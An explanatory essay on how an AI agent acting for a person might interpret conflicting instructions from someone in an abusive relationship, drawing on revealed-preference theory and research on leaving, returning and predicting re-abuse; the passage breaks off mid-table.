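# Inferring What a Person Wants When Attachment and Fear Conflict

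## What is the problem, and what are stated and revealed preferences?

People who live with a violent partner often want incompatible things. A person may both love and fear their partner, and may plan to leave, leave, and then go back. Friends, advocates, police officers and judges have long had to decide how to weigh what such a person says one day against what they do the next. Economists and philosophers have worked on the more general question of how to infer what anyone wants from their words and choices. Developers of AI agents, programs that act for a person in their email, calendar or bank account, now have to answer it too, because an agent can carry out either of two conflicting instructions within seconds.

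An invented case shows the difficulty. Ana has an AI agent with access to her messages, calendar and bank account. On Monday night she tells it she is afraid her partner will hur​t her and asks it to find her somewhere else to stay. It finds a room, and she pays for it until Sunday and goes there that night. On Tuesday and Wednesday she answers some of her partner's messages. On Thursday she asks the agent to tell him she is coming home. She does not mention Monday or ask the agent to cancel the room.

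Ana is made up, but her situation is common. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Violence against women*, 25.8% of women aged 15 to 49 who have been in a relationship have experienced physical or sexual violence from a husband or male partner at least once. Researchers have mostly studied women abused by men, often women in shelters, and know less about other victims.

WHO defines intimate partner violence as behaviour by a partner or former partner that causes physical, sexual or psychological harm, so moving out does not exclude Ana from the definition. Coercive control is a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation, threats and rules that reduces a partner's freedom. In its guidance on the British criminal offence, the Home Office stresses that the offence concerns a pattern over time, not a single incident, so one frightened message could neither establish coercive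 control nor rule it out. The legal definition in West Northamptonshire Council's *Coercive or controlling behaviour* includes cutting a person off from support and depriving them of the means they need for independence and escape. This kind of control affects a person's option set, meaning the choices they actually have and the negative consequences of each.

The principal is the person for whom an AI agent acts, here Ana. Deference means leaving a decision to the principal, which can include asking first, waiting, or obeying a correction. A rule of deference alone does not determine what the agent should do on Thursday, because Ana gave both instructions.

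### Words and choices as evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a person's own comparative evaluation, of the form "Ana prefers X to Y". Nobody else can observe it directly. A stated preference is what a person says they want, in an instruction, an answer or a plan. A revealed preference is what an observer infers about the person's wants from their choices.

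Governments use both stated and revealed preferences to value things that have no price. To value a park with free entry, an analyst can add up the time and money visitors spend getting there, or ask people what they would be willing to pay. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British manual for appraising public spending, ranks evidence from people's choices above evidence from surveys, because survey responses are often biased or inconsistent. It says analysts should use surveys only where they lack robust data on behaviour.

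The method of inferring what people want from their choices goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson. In the 1930s, economists explained purchases by how buyers ranked goods in their minds. In 1938 Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases instead, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands's history of consumer theory, describes the original aim as moving the theory entirely away from mental states. Most economists did not follow Samuelson that far, and many now treat choices as evidence about a ranking in a person's mind.

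*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) gives the modern form of revealed preference. A shopper faces prices p and buys a bundle of goods x. If another bundle y would have cost no more, so that p·x ≥ p·y, the shopper has revealed a preference for x over y. Suppose apples cost €1 and oranges €2. A shopper who spends €10 on four apples and three oranges could have bought two apples and four oranges for the same money, and so has revealed a preference for the first basket. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference requires consistency, meaning that if x is revealed preferred to y, then y must not be revealed preferred to x on another occasion. The shopper can still buy two apples and four oranges another day, but only if the original basket would have cost more at that day's prices.

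By this standard, Ana's acts look contradictory. On Monday she chose the room over home, and on Thursday she chose home even though she had already paid for the room. To infer a single ranking from both choices, an observer has to assume that her ranking stayed the same for those three days, that she had the same options each time, and that each choice followed from the ranking. Any of these assumptions can be false, and the competing interpretations of Thursday's message depend on dropping different ones. How much an observer can infer without all three assumptions is a separate formal question. Her smaller acts also seem to conflict. Paying until Sunday suggests that she meant to stay away for a while, but answering him on Tuesday suggests that she did not want to lose him.

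Her words also support both readings. On Monday she expressed a fear and asked for a bed, but said nothing about ending the relationship. When she wrote on Thursday that she was going back, she didn't retract the fear.

The advice to trust deeds over words helps less here than with parks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an observer can treat a person's answer as a report of what is in their mind or as another piece of behaviour. Much of what Ana's agent receives can be taken both ways. The order "Tell him I'm coming home" states a wish, and giving it is also a choice.

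The closest experimental comparison with AI agents concerns gambling. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write a prompt describing how they liked to choose. The researchers gave the choices to one copy of the model Claude Opus 4.5 and the prompt to another, and asked each copy to predict what the participant would pick in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, the copy with the prompt 71%, and a copy with no information about the participant 65%. As few as two past choices predicted as well as the prompt if they came from the less obvious questions. Among participants for whom one copy did better, 56% handed their decisions to the better one, which is statistically no different from guessing.

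Three percentage points is a small gap, and lotteries are an easy setting because the menu is fixed, nobody punishes the participant for a choice, and the participant's own later choice serves as the right answer. Ana's case has no such answer to check against. Ellis and Huang leave settings where statements and choices conflict for future work, because the principal's true preferences may be unclear there. They do report that when the two copies disagreed and a model then received both kinds of information, Claude followed the written prompt in 67% of those conflicts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. How an AI treats a principal whose words and choices conflict may therefore depend partly on which product the principal uses.

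### Ambivalence, and what it is easy to confuse it with

Ambivalence means having strong reasons or feelings both for and against the same option. Mouradian (2004), a family violence researcher, describes how it arises in women abused by men. The partner's good qualities are real to the woman who chose him, and his charm and remorse may return between violent episodes and keep her hoping. Mouradian writes that many victims want the abuse to end but not the relationship. Ana can want to be with her partner and also want to be out of his reach, and neither desire has to be a mistake.

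Indifference looks similar to ambivalence from outside, because an indifferent person also fails to pick a side. A small bonus tells the two apart. Suppose the agent had found two rooms on the same street at the same price, and Ana had said that either would do. Taking five euros off one room should then decide the matter, because if A is better than B, and B is exactly as good as C, then A should be better than C. But making it five euros cheaper to stay away from her partner would not settle whether to do so. Philosophers call a preference incomplete when a person neither ranks one option above the other nor considers them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether they would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. An ambivalent person may have an incomplete preference, but some people are torn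 even though they know quite well which option they will take.

Missing information differs from ambivalence and is easier to resolve, because ambivalence can persist however much a person learns. Ana may hesitate on Wednesday because she does not know whether her name is on the lease. If it is, she would rather ask him to move out; if it is not, she will look for a flat. Reading the lease would end this hesitation.

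Ambivalence also differs from an ordinary change of mind. Suppose Ana takes a room near her office, can't sleep because of the traffic, and asks for a quieter one. Nothing draws her back to the noisy room, so the agent can rebook without expecting her to reverse again. When an ambivalent person reverses a choice, the reasons for the earlier choice usually remain, and they may outweigh the others again within days.

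Each confusion would lead an agent to a different mistake. If it took Ana to be indifferent, it might choose for her based on price. If it took her to be uninformed, it might send her leaflets. If it treated her reversal on Thursday as an ordinary change of mind, it would cancel the room and discard Monday's message as out of date.

### What Monday's message asked for

"I am afraid he will hurt me" can express a feeling, a forecast and a request at once. As a feeling, it describes Ana's state on Monday night, and a decent response is to acknowledge it. The feeling may be gone by morning even if nothing in the flat has changed. As a forecast, it is about her partner and will turn out true or false. An agent could respond by asking what he has done before or whether something happened that evening, and by pointing her to people trained to assess danger. As a request, it calls for action, which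 Ana made explicit when she asked for a place to stay.

Keeping the request and the forecast apart matters on Thursday because Ana can withdraw the request in one line without withdrawing the forecast. If she no longer feels afraid, that alone does not show that the forecast was wrong.

Fear can also make a person stay with their partner or go back. Mouradian lists threats that abusive men make to stop a woman from leaving or to bring her back: to beat her worse than before, to kill her, to harm her children, relatives or pets, or to take the children through the courts. She thinks a woman who knows how her partner behaves has no reason to doubt that he will at least try to do what he threatens. Fear might explain both why Ana left on Monday and why she is going home on Thursday.

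### Readings of Thursday's message

Perhaps her wishes changed. She may have learned something new, such as that he has agreed to see a counsellor, or she may weigh the same facts differently after three nights alone. Philosophers call the first a change of belief and the second a change of value. In either case, Thursday's message has replaced Monday's as her current view. But an agent that always obeys the latest message takes a risk. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI systems and changing preferences, warns that fitting a system to a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. The warning applies equally to both messages.

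Ana may instead want the same things as before but have fewer options. The money may run out on Sunday, or he may have threatened her sister. Mouradian notes that some abusers restrict a woman's access to money, work and a car, and that leaving can mean a period of homelessness. Thursday's message would then reflect the least bad option left, and we could infer little from it about what Ana would choose if she had a safe flat and a month's rent. The option she wants most, home without the violence, may not have been open to her on either day. People disagree about where to draw the line between changed wishes and changed options. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much of what looks like a change in taste is people with stable tastes responding to new prices, incomes or information.

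Ana may also be making a mistake by her own standards, which are the ones that matter here. An observer who thinks going home is foolish will be drawn to this reading, but the evidence for it would be something Ana said earlier or says on reflection, not the observer's opinion. The philosopher Richard Arneson described a person's ideally considered preferences as those they would have after thorough deliberation "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood", and without errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out what those preferences would be. Ana was hardly calm on Monday night either, so if she made a mistake, it could have been leaving.

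These readings can be true together. Ana may miss him, be short of money, and expect to regret going back.

All of them depend on Ana having written Thursday's message, and she may not have. If her partner typed it, it is no evidence of what she wants. Chayn, an organisation that publishes guidance for survivors of abuse, warns that someone with access to a person's accounts may read private messages, delete them or impersonate the owner. Leeds City Council's *What is coercive control?* includes controlling a partner's social media accounts and following the partner with tracking apps among its examples of abuse.

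Dictated messages are harder to classify. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to coercive control, opens with a woman whose partner insists on seeing her location at all times. She has stopped arguing and asks an AI assistant to draft the letter he expects, in which she apologises for refusing, takes the blame and promises to keep her location on. She types the request herself, so it is a stated preference in form, but its content comes from her partner. If Ana wrote on Thursday with her partner on the phone telling her what to say, her message is good evidence of the options she has but poor evidence of what she wants.

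The agent's own records add to the danger. *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI*, from the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) in the United States, warns survivors that most AI tools store what people tell them and that some share it. If Ana's partner can open her account, he may already have read what she wrote on Monday. If he hasn't, he could learn of her fear from a reply on Thursday asking whether she still feels unsafe. This risk is one reason the choice between acting and asking is harder than it looks.

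## Why do people leave abusive partners, return, and stay attached?

Many people who leave an abusive partner go back, as Ana does on Thursday. Griffing, Ragin and colleagues interviewed 90 women in an urban domestic violence shelter for *Domestic Violence Survivors' Self-Identified Reasons for Returning to Abusive Relationships* (2002). Two thirds had left and returned at least once. Within that group, 88.3% reported at least two earlier attempts to end the relationship, and 33.5% five or more. Yet 74.4% of the 90 women said they were "not at all likely" to return this time, and 57.8% could not name anything that might make them consider it.

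Sixty of the women had gone back to their partners before, and 67 now said they were "not at all likely" to go back, so at least 37 of those 67 had gone back before. Griffing and colleagues concluded that the women appeared to underestimate their chances of returning. They may be right, but they compared the women's predictions with their pasts, and the interviews could not show what the women did next. A woman who has gone back several times may still be right that she won't do so again.

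A history of returning is a poor reason to expect another return. *Leaving an Abusive Partner* (Anderson and Saunders, 2003) reviewed the research on what predicts leaving. In four of the eight studies that looked at earlier separations, women who had separated more often were more likely to leave. *Factors That Influence Battered Women to Leave Their Abusive Relationships* followed 448 Seattle women for nine months and also found that having left before predicted leaving. Short separations may teach a person how to manage on their own.

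Women's stated plans also give some indication of whether they will return. In a 1981 study of 74 shelter residents that Anderson and Saunders include, women who left the shelter not intending to return to their partners were more often living apart from them six to ten weeks later.

The rate of returning in Griffing's sample is hard to compare with rates in other studies, because researchers count different things. Anderson and Saunders point out that some researchers record what a woman plans to do when she leaves a shelter, some record where she goes that day, and some record whether she is with her partner months or years later, by which time she may have left and returned several times. Most of these studies also recruited through shelters, so they missed women who went to a sister's house or never left.

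### Does it take seven attempts?

The best-known figure about leaving is that it takes seven attempts on average. The University of Warwick repeats it on a support page and credits the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. In January 2015 Jacob Kabrud, a graduate research assistant at Boise State University, wrote to national organisations and researchers to try to find the study behind it. His colleague Adriane Bang (2015) shared the correspondence on a mailing list for people who work against gender-based violence on campuses.

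Nobody in the correspondence could identify the source of the number. When the researcher Jacquelyn Campbell first heard it, she had looked for it in Lewis Okun's work on 300 women in a shelter and not found it, and her own studies had not counted attempts. Patty Branco, of the National Resource Center on Domestic Violence, came closest. She found a 1998 handbook on safety planning that credits Okun's 1986 book with a different number, an average of five separations before a woman left permanently.

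The website DomesticShelters.org still uses the figure in its quiz *The Trouble With Leaving*, which gives seven as the correct answer and then adds that most experts find leaving hard to quantify. Even a sound average would depend on whether a night at a friend's house counts as an attempt, and it would leave out everyone who never managed to leave. Ana's agent could not use it to determine whether this is her second attempt of two or her second of nine.

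### Staying away, staying, and going back and forth

Bell, Goodman and Dutton (2009), in *Variations in Help-Seeking, Battered Women's Relationship Course, Emotional Well-Being*, followed 206 women for a year through five rounds of interviews. The women were mostly Black and on low incomes, and all had sought help for violence by a current or former male partner. The researchers' earlier 2007 paper compared these women's situations at the end of the year. Across physical abuse, psychological abuse and stalking, women who left and stayed away did best, followed by those who never left, those who stayed for a while and then left, and lastly those who moved in and out of the relationship.

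In the 2009 paper, violence tended to drop more slowly over the year for women who went back and forth than for women who were consistently apart from their partner or consistently with him. Emotional wellbeing hardly differed between the groups, either at the start or over time. In the 2007 analysis, quality of life was slightly higher among women who stayed away all year than among those who stayed with their partner, but the difference was only marginally significant.

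Continuing violence may drive a woman out again, or a partner who alternates between threats and apologies may cause both the violence and her leaving and returning, so the pattern is not necessarily harmful in itself. Bell and colleagues suggest that how a woman leaves may matter more than whether she leaves, and that women who stay may sometimes fare better than women who go.

Feeling worse after leaving is also weak evidence that leaving was a mistake. Anderson and Saunders found that some groups of women had more trauma symptoms and depression just after separating than women who were still in the relationship. Those symptoms tend to decline over the following months, although a substantial proportion of women continue to suffer. If Ana is miserable on Wednesday, it could be partly because she has spent three days in a rented room.

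### Traumatic bonding

The psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed in 1981 that abuse can strengthen attachment. Their theory, traumatic bonding, requires that one partner have much more power than the other and alternate between mistreatment and kindness. After a frightening episode, the person who caused the fear also provides relief and affection. Because the good periods are unpredictable, the weaker partner keeps waiting for the next one.

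*Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* (1993) tested the theory with 75 women who had recently left abusive relationships, 50 of which had involved physical violence. The women gave interviews and filled in questionnaires soon after the separation and again six months later. By then, their attachment to the former partner had fallen by only about 27%. The total amount of abuse, how intermittent it had been and the difference in power between the partners together accounted for 55% of the variation in how attached the women still felt.

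That is a large share for a psychological study, and it fits the theory. But the 55% is for all three variables together, so it does not show how much alternation, the distinctive part of the theory, contributed. All the women had left, so the study was about lasting attachment and could not show that attachment makes people return. A woman who still felt strongly about her former partner may also have remembered the relationship differently.

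Griffing and colleagues found that women who had left before were more likely than those leaving for the first time to say they might go back because of attachment. Women who gave this reason were also more likely to have gone back because of attachment in the past. In a later study of 104 survivors, *Reasons for Returning to Abusive Relationships*, Griffing, Ragin and colleagues (2005) found that the 34 women who had been sexually abused as children reported more past separations and more often attributed their returns to attachment. They did not think they were more likely than the others to return again.

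### The investment model

The psychologist Caryl Rusbult developed a more general account, which applies to friendships and jobs as well as to couples. In her investment model, people stay when they are committed, and commitment depends on three things:

commitment = satisfaction + investments − quality of alternatives

Investments are whatever a person would lose by leaving, such as years of effort, a marriage, shared friends or a home. Suppose we score Ana's satisfaction at 2, her investments at 6 and her alternatives at 3. Her commitment is then 2 + 6 − 3 = 5. If a friend offers her a flat for a year and her alternatives rise to 6, her commitment falls to 2, although she feels the same about her partner. In practice, researchers estimate a weight for each term instead of counting them equally.

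Rusbult and Martz (1995), in *Remaining in an Abusive Relationship*, tested the investment model on intake interviews from a women's shelter. Commitment was higher among women who had poorer economic alternatives, had invested more (by marrying, for example) or reported less severe abuse. Commitment also predicted whether women returned to their partners immediately after leaving the shelter. Bell and Naugle (2005), in *Understanding Stay/Leave Decisions in Violent Relationships*, reported that the model explains only roughly 21 to 33% of the variation in these decisions.

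They also object that the model is partly circular. If "commitment" means little more than an inclination to stay, it is not surprising that committed people stay, and the model does not explain how commitment develops or how it could change.

The word "commitment" can also mislead because it sounds like devotion. *Running on empty* introduced a scale of nonvoluntary dependence, meaning dependence on a relationship that a person does not stay in freely. People who scored high tended to be more committed, but their scores were unrelated to their satisfaction. Someone can be highly committed in Rusbult's sense because they have nowhere else to go.

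Studies disagree about which factor matters most. Rhatigan and Axsom (2006), in *Using the Investment Model to Understand Battered Women's Commitment to Abusive Relationships*, gave questionnaires to 51 women and found that satisfaction had the greatest effect on commitment. In their review, Anderson and Saunders list only resources and investments as significant predictors of whether the women in Rusbult and Martz's study later left. The two studies used different samples and measures, and they also examined different outcomes. Satisfaction may influence how committed women say they are more than it influences whether they leave.

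In *Leaving an Abusive Dating Relationship*, Edwards, Gidycz and Murphy (2014) compared the investment model with the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people act on their intentions, and that these depend on their attitude to the act, what others think of it and how much control they believe they have over it. They surveyed 169 college women in abusive relationships and checked about four months later who had left. Both models fitted the data, but planned behaviour fitted better. Women in college dating relationships are less likely than women in shelters to share a lease or children with their partner, so intention may matter more for the college women.

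Leaving also takes more deliberate action than staying. Bell and Naugle note that ending a marriage requires steps such as moving out and filing papers, whereas a person can continue it by doing nothing. A month in which Ana takes no steps is therefore weaker evidence of what she wants than the night she packed a bag.

### Approach-avoidance conflict

The third account explains how a person could leave and return without any change in what they feel. Kurt Lewin, one of the founders of social psychology, used the term approach-avoidance conflict for cases where the same thing attracts and repels. Neal Miller then drew on experiments with animals to model the conflict as two lines, one for the pull towards a goal and one for the push away from it. Both rise as the animal gets closer to the goal, but the push rises more steeply.

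Let d be Ana's distance from her partner, physical or psychological, and suppose that

attachment (approach) = 6 − 0.5d

fear (avoidance) = 9 − 1.5d

The numbers are invented. The lines cross where 6 − 0.5d = 9 − 1.5d, which gives d = 3.

| Distance d | Attachment | Fear | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 7.5 | Fear, by 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Neither |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Attachment, by 2 |

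Subtracting fear from attachment leaves d − 3. When she is closer than 3, fear is stronger and she moves away, but when she is further away than that, attachment is stronger and she moves back. She should settle at 3 or move back and forth around it.

A person can rarely live at 3, though. Ana can live in the flat, at about 1, where she wants to leave, or in the rented room, at about 5, where she wants to go home. The same two lines produce both Monday's message and Thursday's, so on this account neither message shows a change of heart. Answering her partner's texts from the room may be as near to 3 as she can get.

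The model also limits what an observer can infer from Ana's movements. If she misses him more and the attachment line rises to 7 − 0.5d, the lines cross at d = 2. If instead he apologises and the fear line drops to 8 − 1.5d, they also cross at d = 2. An observer would see the same step towards him in both cases, but her fear at the new point is 6 in the first case and 5 in the second. Garcia-Guerrero and colleagues (2022) describe using location to infer the *relative* strength of the two motives, and an observer cannot infer more than that from location.

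Most of the evidence comes from animals. *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* describes an experiment modelled on Miller's, in which food was placed on a floor that gave hungry mice electric shocks. Weak and strong shocks reduced eating by similar amounts but had very different effects on how the mice moved around the chamber. Some researchers have applied the idea to people. In *Miller (1944) revisited*, Boyd, Robinson and Fetterman (2011) timed people's movements towards pleasant stimuli and away from unpleasant ones in three experiments with 291 participants. *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* (2026) uses the two gradients to model how people moved in relation to other players in a control task.

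None of this involved violent partners. A section of the textbook *It Could Happen to Anyone* applies approach-avoidance conflict to abused women, but nobody appears to have measured the two gradients in people with abusive partners. Measuring them would be hard because "distance" would have to combine physical distance, time apart and unanswered messages.

The model also may not apply to people, because a mouse that steps off the grid is safe from the shocks, whereas leaving a violent partner can increase the danger. Someone who goes home because their partner has threatened their family is returning out of fear, but in the model fear only pushes people away. The model is useful mainly as a proof that steady feelings can produce reversals, though we don't know whether they produced Ana's.

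### Money, housing, children and threats

Practical obstacles often predict leaving better than feelings do. Anderson and Saunders found that income was one of the most consistent predictors, and possibly the strongest, even when researchers controlled for psychological factors. Women with their own income, including welfare payments, were much more likely to leave. In 1984, Strube and Barbour studied 251 women who were living with their abuser when they sought counselling at a county attorney's office. Having a job was a better predictor of leaving than the woman's feelings about the relationship.

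Women's own explanations for returning can differ from the factors that predict whether they leave. In Lesser's 1990 study of 58 former shelter residents, only 15% said they had returned because they depended on their partner financially or needed somewhere to go. Yet income was the best single predictor of who left. Anderson and Saunders suggest that a woman may find it less disturbing to believe she is staying for the good in the relationship than to believe she is trapped.

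That is possible, but both findings can be true without anyone deceiving herself. A factor can predict who leaves only if it differs between people. If nearly all the women loved their partners and only some had money, money would predict who left even if love drew each of them back. The figures do not show that a particular woman has misreported her reasons, but they make it worth asking about money even when she talks only about love.

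Recent interviews show how these pressures combine. Mabunda, Mokgatle and Madiba (2025) interviewed 11 women in South African shelters for *Turning Points as a Catalyst for Escaping Partner Violence*. Some had gone back to their partners after an apology, because they had no permanent place to live, or because their parents did not welcome them. One returned because her mother kept complaining about money and asking when she would leave. Another had to ask her partner for a place to stay during a strict Covid lockdown, when people needed a permit to be on the street.

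Some of those women had not chosen to leave. Their partners had thrown them out, one in her slippers, so it would be wrong to count their departures as a revealed preference for leaving. Others had detached themselves long before they moved out, including one who told the interviewer, "I left him a long time ago while staying with him". Whether a woman lives with her partner or apart from him can therefore be a poor guide to her attachment.

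For *Behind the Decision*, Janković (2025) interviewed 15 women in a Serbian safe house three times each and used the last interview to check the interpretation with them. One woman with a child had gone back because nobody in her family would take them in. The women also described love, pity for their partner, hope that he would change, shame, and pressure to keep the family together. Fear of worse or fatal violence was a reason to stay, and escalating violence was a reason to leave.

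The women in both studies often left to protect their children, but a mother who asks for help may also fear losing them. In *Domestic abuse disclosure in perinatal healthcare settings*, Knotts, Easter and colleagues (2026) analysed interviews with seven British mothers whose babies the authorities had removed at birth. Professionals in such cases often hold mothers responsible for "failure to protect" their children, even when the mothers are victims too. Fear and inadequate support made it harder for these women to disclose the abuse. If Ana had a baby, she might have good reason to tell her agent things she would not tell a midwife.

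All of these interviewees were in shelters or in contact with support organisations, and the samples are tiny, so the interviews show which reasons occur but not how common each one is.

Research on men is scarcer still. *Decision-Making and Abuse, What Relationship in Victims of Violence?* (Lausi, Burrai and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies with 90,106 participants, of whom 57 were men. Bell and Naugle acknowledge that most theories of staying and leaving assume a female victim and a male abuser. There is some practical guidance for same-sex couples but little measurement. The University of Warwick notes on its page that an abuser can threaten to reveal a partner's sexuality or gender to others. This threat would make leaving harder in a way that studies of income and housing would miss.

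### Is attachment a disorder?

Advocates have historical reasons to distrust psychological explanations of why women stay. Anderson and Saunders recount that until the 1970s, the dominant explanation was the Freudian idea that abused women had a need for pain. The psychologist Lenore Walker then proposed learned helplessness, in which repeated harm that a woman cannot control teaches her that nothing she does will help, so she stops trying. Bell and Naugle found modest support for this theory, mostly in evidence that abused women have more symptoms of depression. The theory fits poorly with Griffing's sample, in which about 20 of the 90 women had already tried to end the relationship five or more times.

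A recent version of the psychological approach uses medical language. *Pathological Affective Dependence as a Risk Factor for Intimate Partner Violence* (2025) uses the concept of pathological affective dependence, which Pugliese and colleagues introduced in 2023. They define it as excessive attachment to an abusive, violent or manipulative partner, together with an overwhelming belief that the relationship must continue. According to *The Perception of Trustworthiness and Emotional Identification in Women* (2025), a pilot study that draws on the same theory, survivors alternate between needing to separate and needing to stay or return, without resolving the conflict.

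That describes Ana's week fairly accurately, but the words "excessive" and "pathological" are open to objection. A woman who loves her partner, has no money and has seen him behave well for months might go back and forth in the same way while weighing her situation sensibly. Janković warns that explanations based on a victim's personality risk blaming her for the abuse, and argues that psychological differences between abused women and others result from the abuse. Gondolf and Fisher, who studied women in 50 Texas shelters in the 1980s, regarded repeated separations as persistent efforts to get free.

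The objection is weaker against traumatic bonding, because Dutton and Painter looked for the cause in the partner's behavior. On their account, almost anyone might form such a bond if treated the same way. The objection is also not a reason to play down attachment itself. Women in the shelter studies gave attachment as a reason in their own words, so ignoring it out of respect for them would mean disregarding what they said.

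Some people may well have an attachment so compulsive that they would want help to end it. But returning to a violent partner is not enough to identify them, since people can also return because of threats, a lack of housing or ordinary hope. Better evidence would be how they view the attachment when they are safe and have somewhere else to live, but few of the women in these studies had both.

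## How well does a person's fear predict danger?

Ana predicted in her message on Monday that her partner would hurt her. Researchers have tested predictions like hers by asking women how likely they think another assault is, then asking some months later what happened.

*Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Validation Study* (Roehl, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2005) reports what was then the largest test of this kind, the RAVE study. Researchers interviewed 1,307 women in New York City and Los Angeles County who had sought help for violence by a male partner or former partner. Nearly half were asking family courts for protection orders, 400 came to the study through emergency calls to the Los Angeles sheriff, and most of the others were in shelters. Each woman rated from 1 to 10 how likely the man was to abuse her physically in the next year, and how likely he was to hurt her seriously.

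The researchers also gave each woman two of four risk instruments, chosen at random. The Danger Assessment has 20 yes-or-no questions designed to detect a risk of lethal violence. Advocates use it with victims, and some safety-planning software includes it. DV-MOSAIC is a computer-assisted method with 46 items. Court and probation officers use the other two, the Domestic Violence Screening Instrument (DVSI), which has 12 questions, and the Kingston Screening Instrument for Domestic Violence (K-SID), which has 10. Their questions cover the offender and other risk factors.

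Six to twelve months later the researchers reached 782 of the women, or 60%. Those they could not reach had reported more frequent severe violence at the start, so the study may understate how often assaults recurred. After excluding women who could have had no contact with the man, the researchers compared ratings with outcomes:

| Woman's own rating | Reported any assault | Reported severe assault |
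|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 23.3% | 12.7% |
| Moderate (5) | 36.6% | 20.7% |
| High (6–10) | 39.1% | 24.8% |

The middle column groups women by their rating of any physical abuse, and the last column by their rating of serious harm. Women who expected more violence did experience more, but most of the difference was between women who gave low ratings and everyone else. A woman who answered 5 was almost as likely to report another assault as one who answered 6 or more.

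### What a rating adds to the base rate

Of the 749 women in the middle column, 241 reported another assault. This base rate of 32.2% is the best estimate for a woman in the study before we know her rating. To update it, we need to know how often women gave a high rating among those who later reported an assault and among those who did not. In the first group, 55.6% had given a high rating (the rating's sensitivity). In the second, 58.9% had given a lower rating (its specificity), so 41.1% had given a high one.

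A high rating therefore multiplies the odds of another assault by 0.556 / 0.411, or about 1.35. The starting odds are 0.322 / 0.678 = 0.475, so the new odds are about 0.64. That is a probability of 0.64 / 1.64, or about 39%.

Of the women who later reported an assault, 30.3% had rated another assault as unlikely, compared with 47.2% of the other women. A low rating therefore multiplies the odds of another assault by about 0.64. This lowers the probability, but about 23% of the women who gave low ratings still reported an assault.

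Ana didn't mention her fear on Thursday, and nobody had asked her about it. Her silence should lower an estimate of the danger she is in by less than a low fear rating would, particularly if her partner might be reading her messages.

The danger implied by a rating also depends on how common repeat violence is in the population. *Revictimisation Across Types of Interpersonal Violence*, a meta-analysis of 19 longitudinal studies, put the average rate of repeat victimisation by intimate partners at 53.4%. If ratings were as informative in that population as in RAVE, a high rating would raise the probability to about 61% and a low one would reduce it to about 42%. A woman in that population who felt fairly safe would then be in slightly more danger than a woman in RAVE who felt unsafe.

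### Women's ratings and the instruments

The researchers compared all five methods by the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off. The area therefore doesn't depend on where anyone draws the line between low and high risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman who experienced another assault had a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who did not, counting ties as half. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1.

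| Method | Any assault | Severe assault | Any assault, adjusted for protective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger Assessment | 0.635 | 0.670 | 0.674 |
| Women's own ratings | 0.599 | 0.610 | 0.619 |
| K-SID | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.606 |
| DV-MOSAIC | 0.513 | 0.589 | 0.583 |
| DVSI | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.595 |

In predicting any assault, a single question to the woman did better than three of the four instruments, which were hardly better than chance before adjustment. The comparison is a little unfair because those three were designed to use police records or information about the offender as well, while the researchers relied on interviews with the women.

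The Danger Assessment did best throughout, though not by a wide margin. Its clearest advantage was in identifying women at low risk. Only 3% of the women in its lowest category reported a severe assault, compared with 12.7% of those who rated their own risk of serious harm as low, but that category contained just 67 women. Jacquelyn Campbell, who developed the Danger Assessment, was one of the study's lead investigators, so results from other teams are especially important as a check.

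These figures leave out arrest records. When the researchers added them, along with the women they could not reach again, the area under the curve for any assault fell to 0.613 for the Danger Assessment and 0.572 for women's own ratings. Arrests were the only evidence about the added women, and criminal records captured just 18% of the assaults reported by the women who were reached again, so the lower figures mostly reflect missing assaults. Because police records miss so many assaults, a partner's clean record is weak evidence that he has not been violent.

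### Why accurate fear can look mistaken

People who expect violence can act to prevent it, which makes their predictions look wrong. Suppose 100 women each face a 60% chance of assault if they change nothing, and all of them rate their risk as high. Half go into hiding, which cuts their chance to 10%. We would expect 30 assaults among the women who changed nothing and 5 among those who hid. A researcher would record the other 65 cases as false alarms, although every woman had judged her initial risk correctly.

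Something like this happened in RAVE. Of the women who gave high ratings, 36% lived in hiding at some point during the follow-up, compared with 24% of those who gave low ratings, and 50% chose to avoid contact with the man, compared with 35%. Roehl and colleagues found that in 91% of the cases they followed up, the woman or the authorities had taken a step that could have reduced the risk. When they adjusted for steps such as going to a shelter, changing the locks and jailing the man, every method became more accurate.

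Women's own ratings improved least. The researchers suggest, but could not confirm, that women may already have taken their plans into account when they answered. For example, a woman might answer 3 because she is about to move to another city, not because she thinks the man is harmless.

On Monday, Ana predicted what would happen if she stayed at the flat, but she left that night. If nothing happened to her on Tuesday or Wednesday, that would be hardly any evidence that she was wrong. If she told her agent on Thursday that she now felt fairly safe, the agent would need to know whether she meant in the rented room or at home.

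### Who overestimates and who underestimates

Bennett Cattaneo, Bell and colleagues (2007), in *Intimate Partner Violence Victims' Accuracy in Assessing their Risk of Re-abuse*, looked more closely at the mistakes women make in predicting further abuse. They followed women who had sought help from a shelter or a court in one American city, and analysed the answers of 246, most of whom were African American and had low incomes. The women rated how likely their partner was to injure them or try to kill them within a year. Eighteen months later, the researchers asked them what had happened.

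| Prediction | No new violence | New violence |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 134 | 36 |
| High risk | 48 | 28 |

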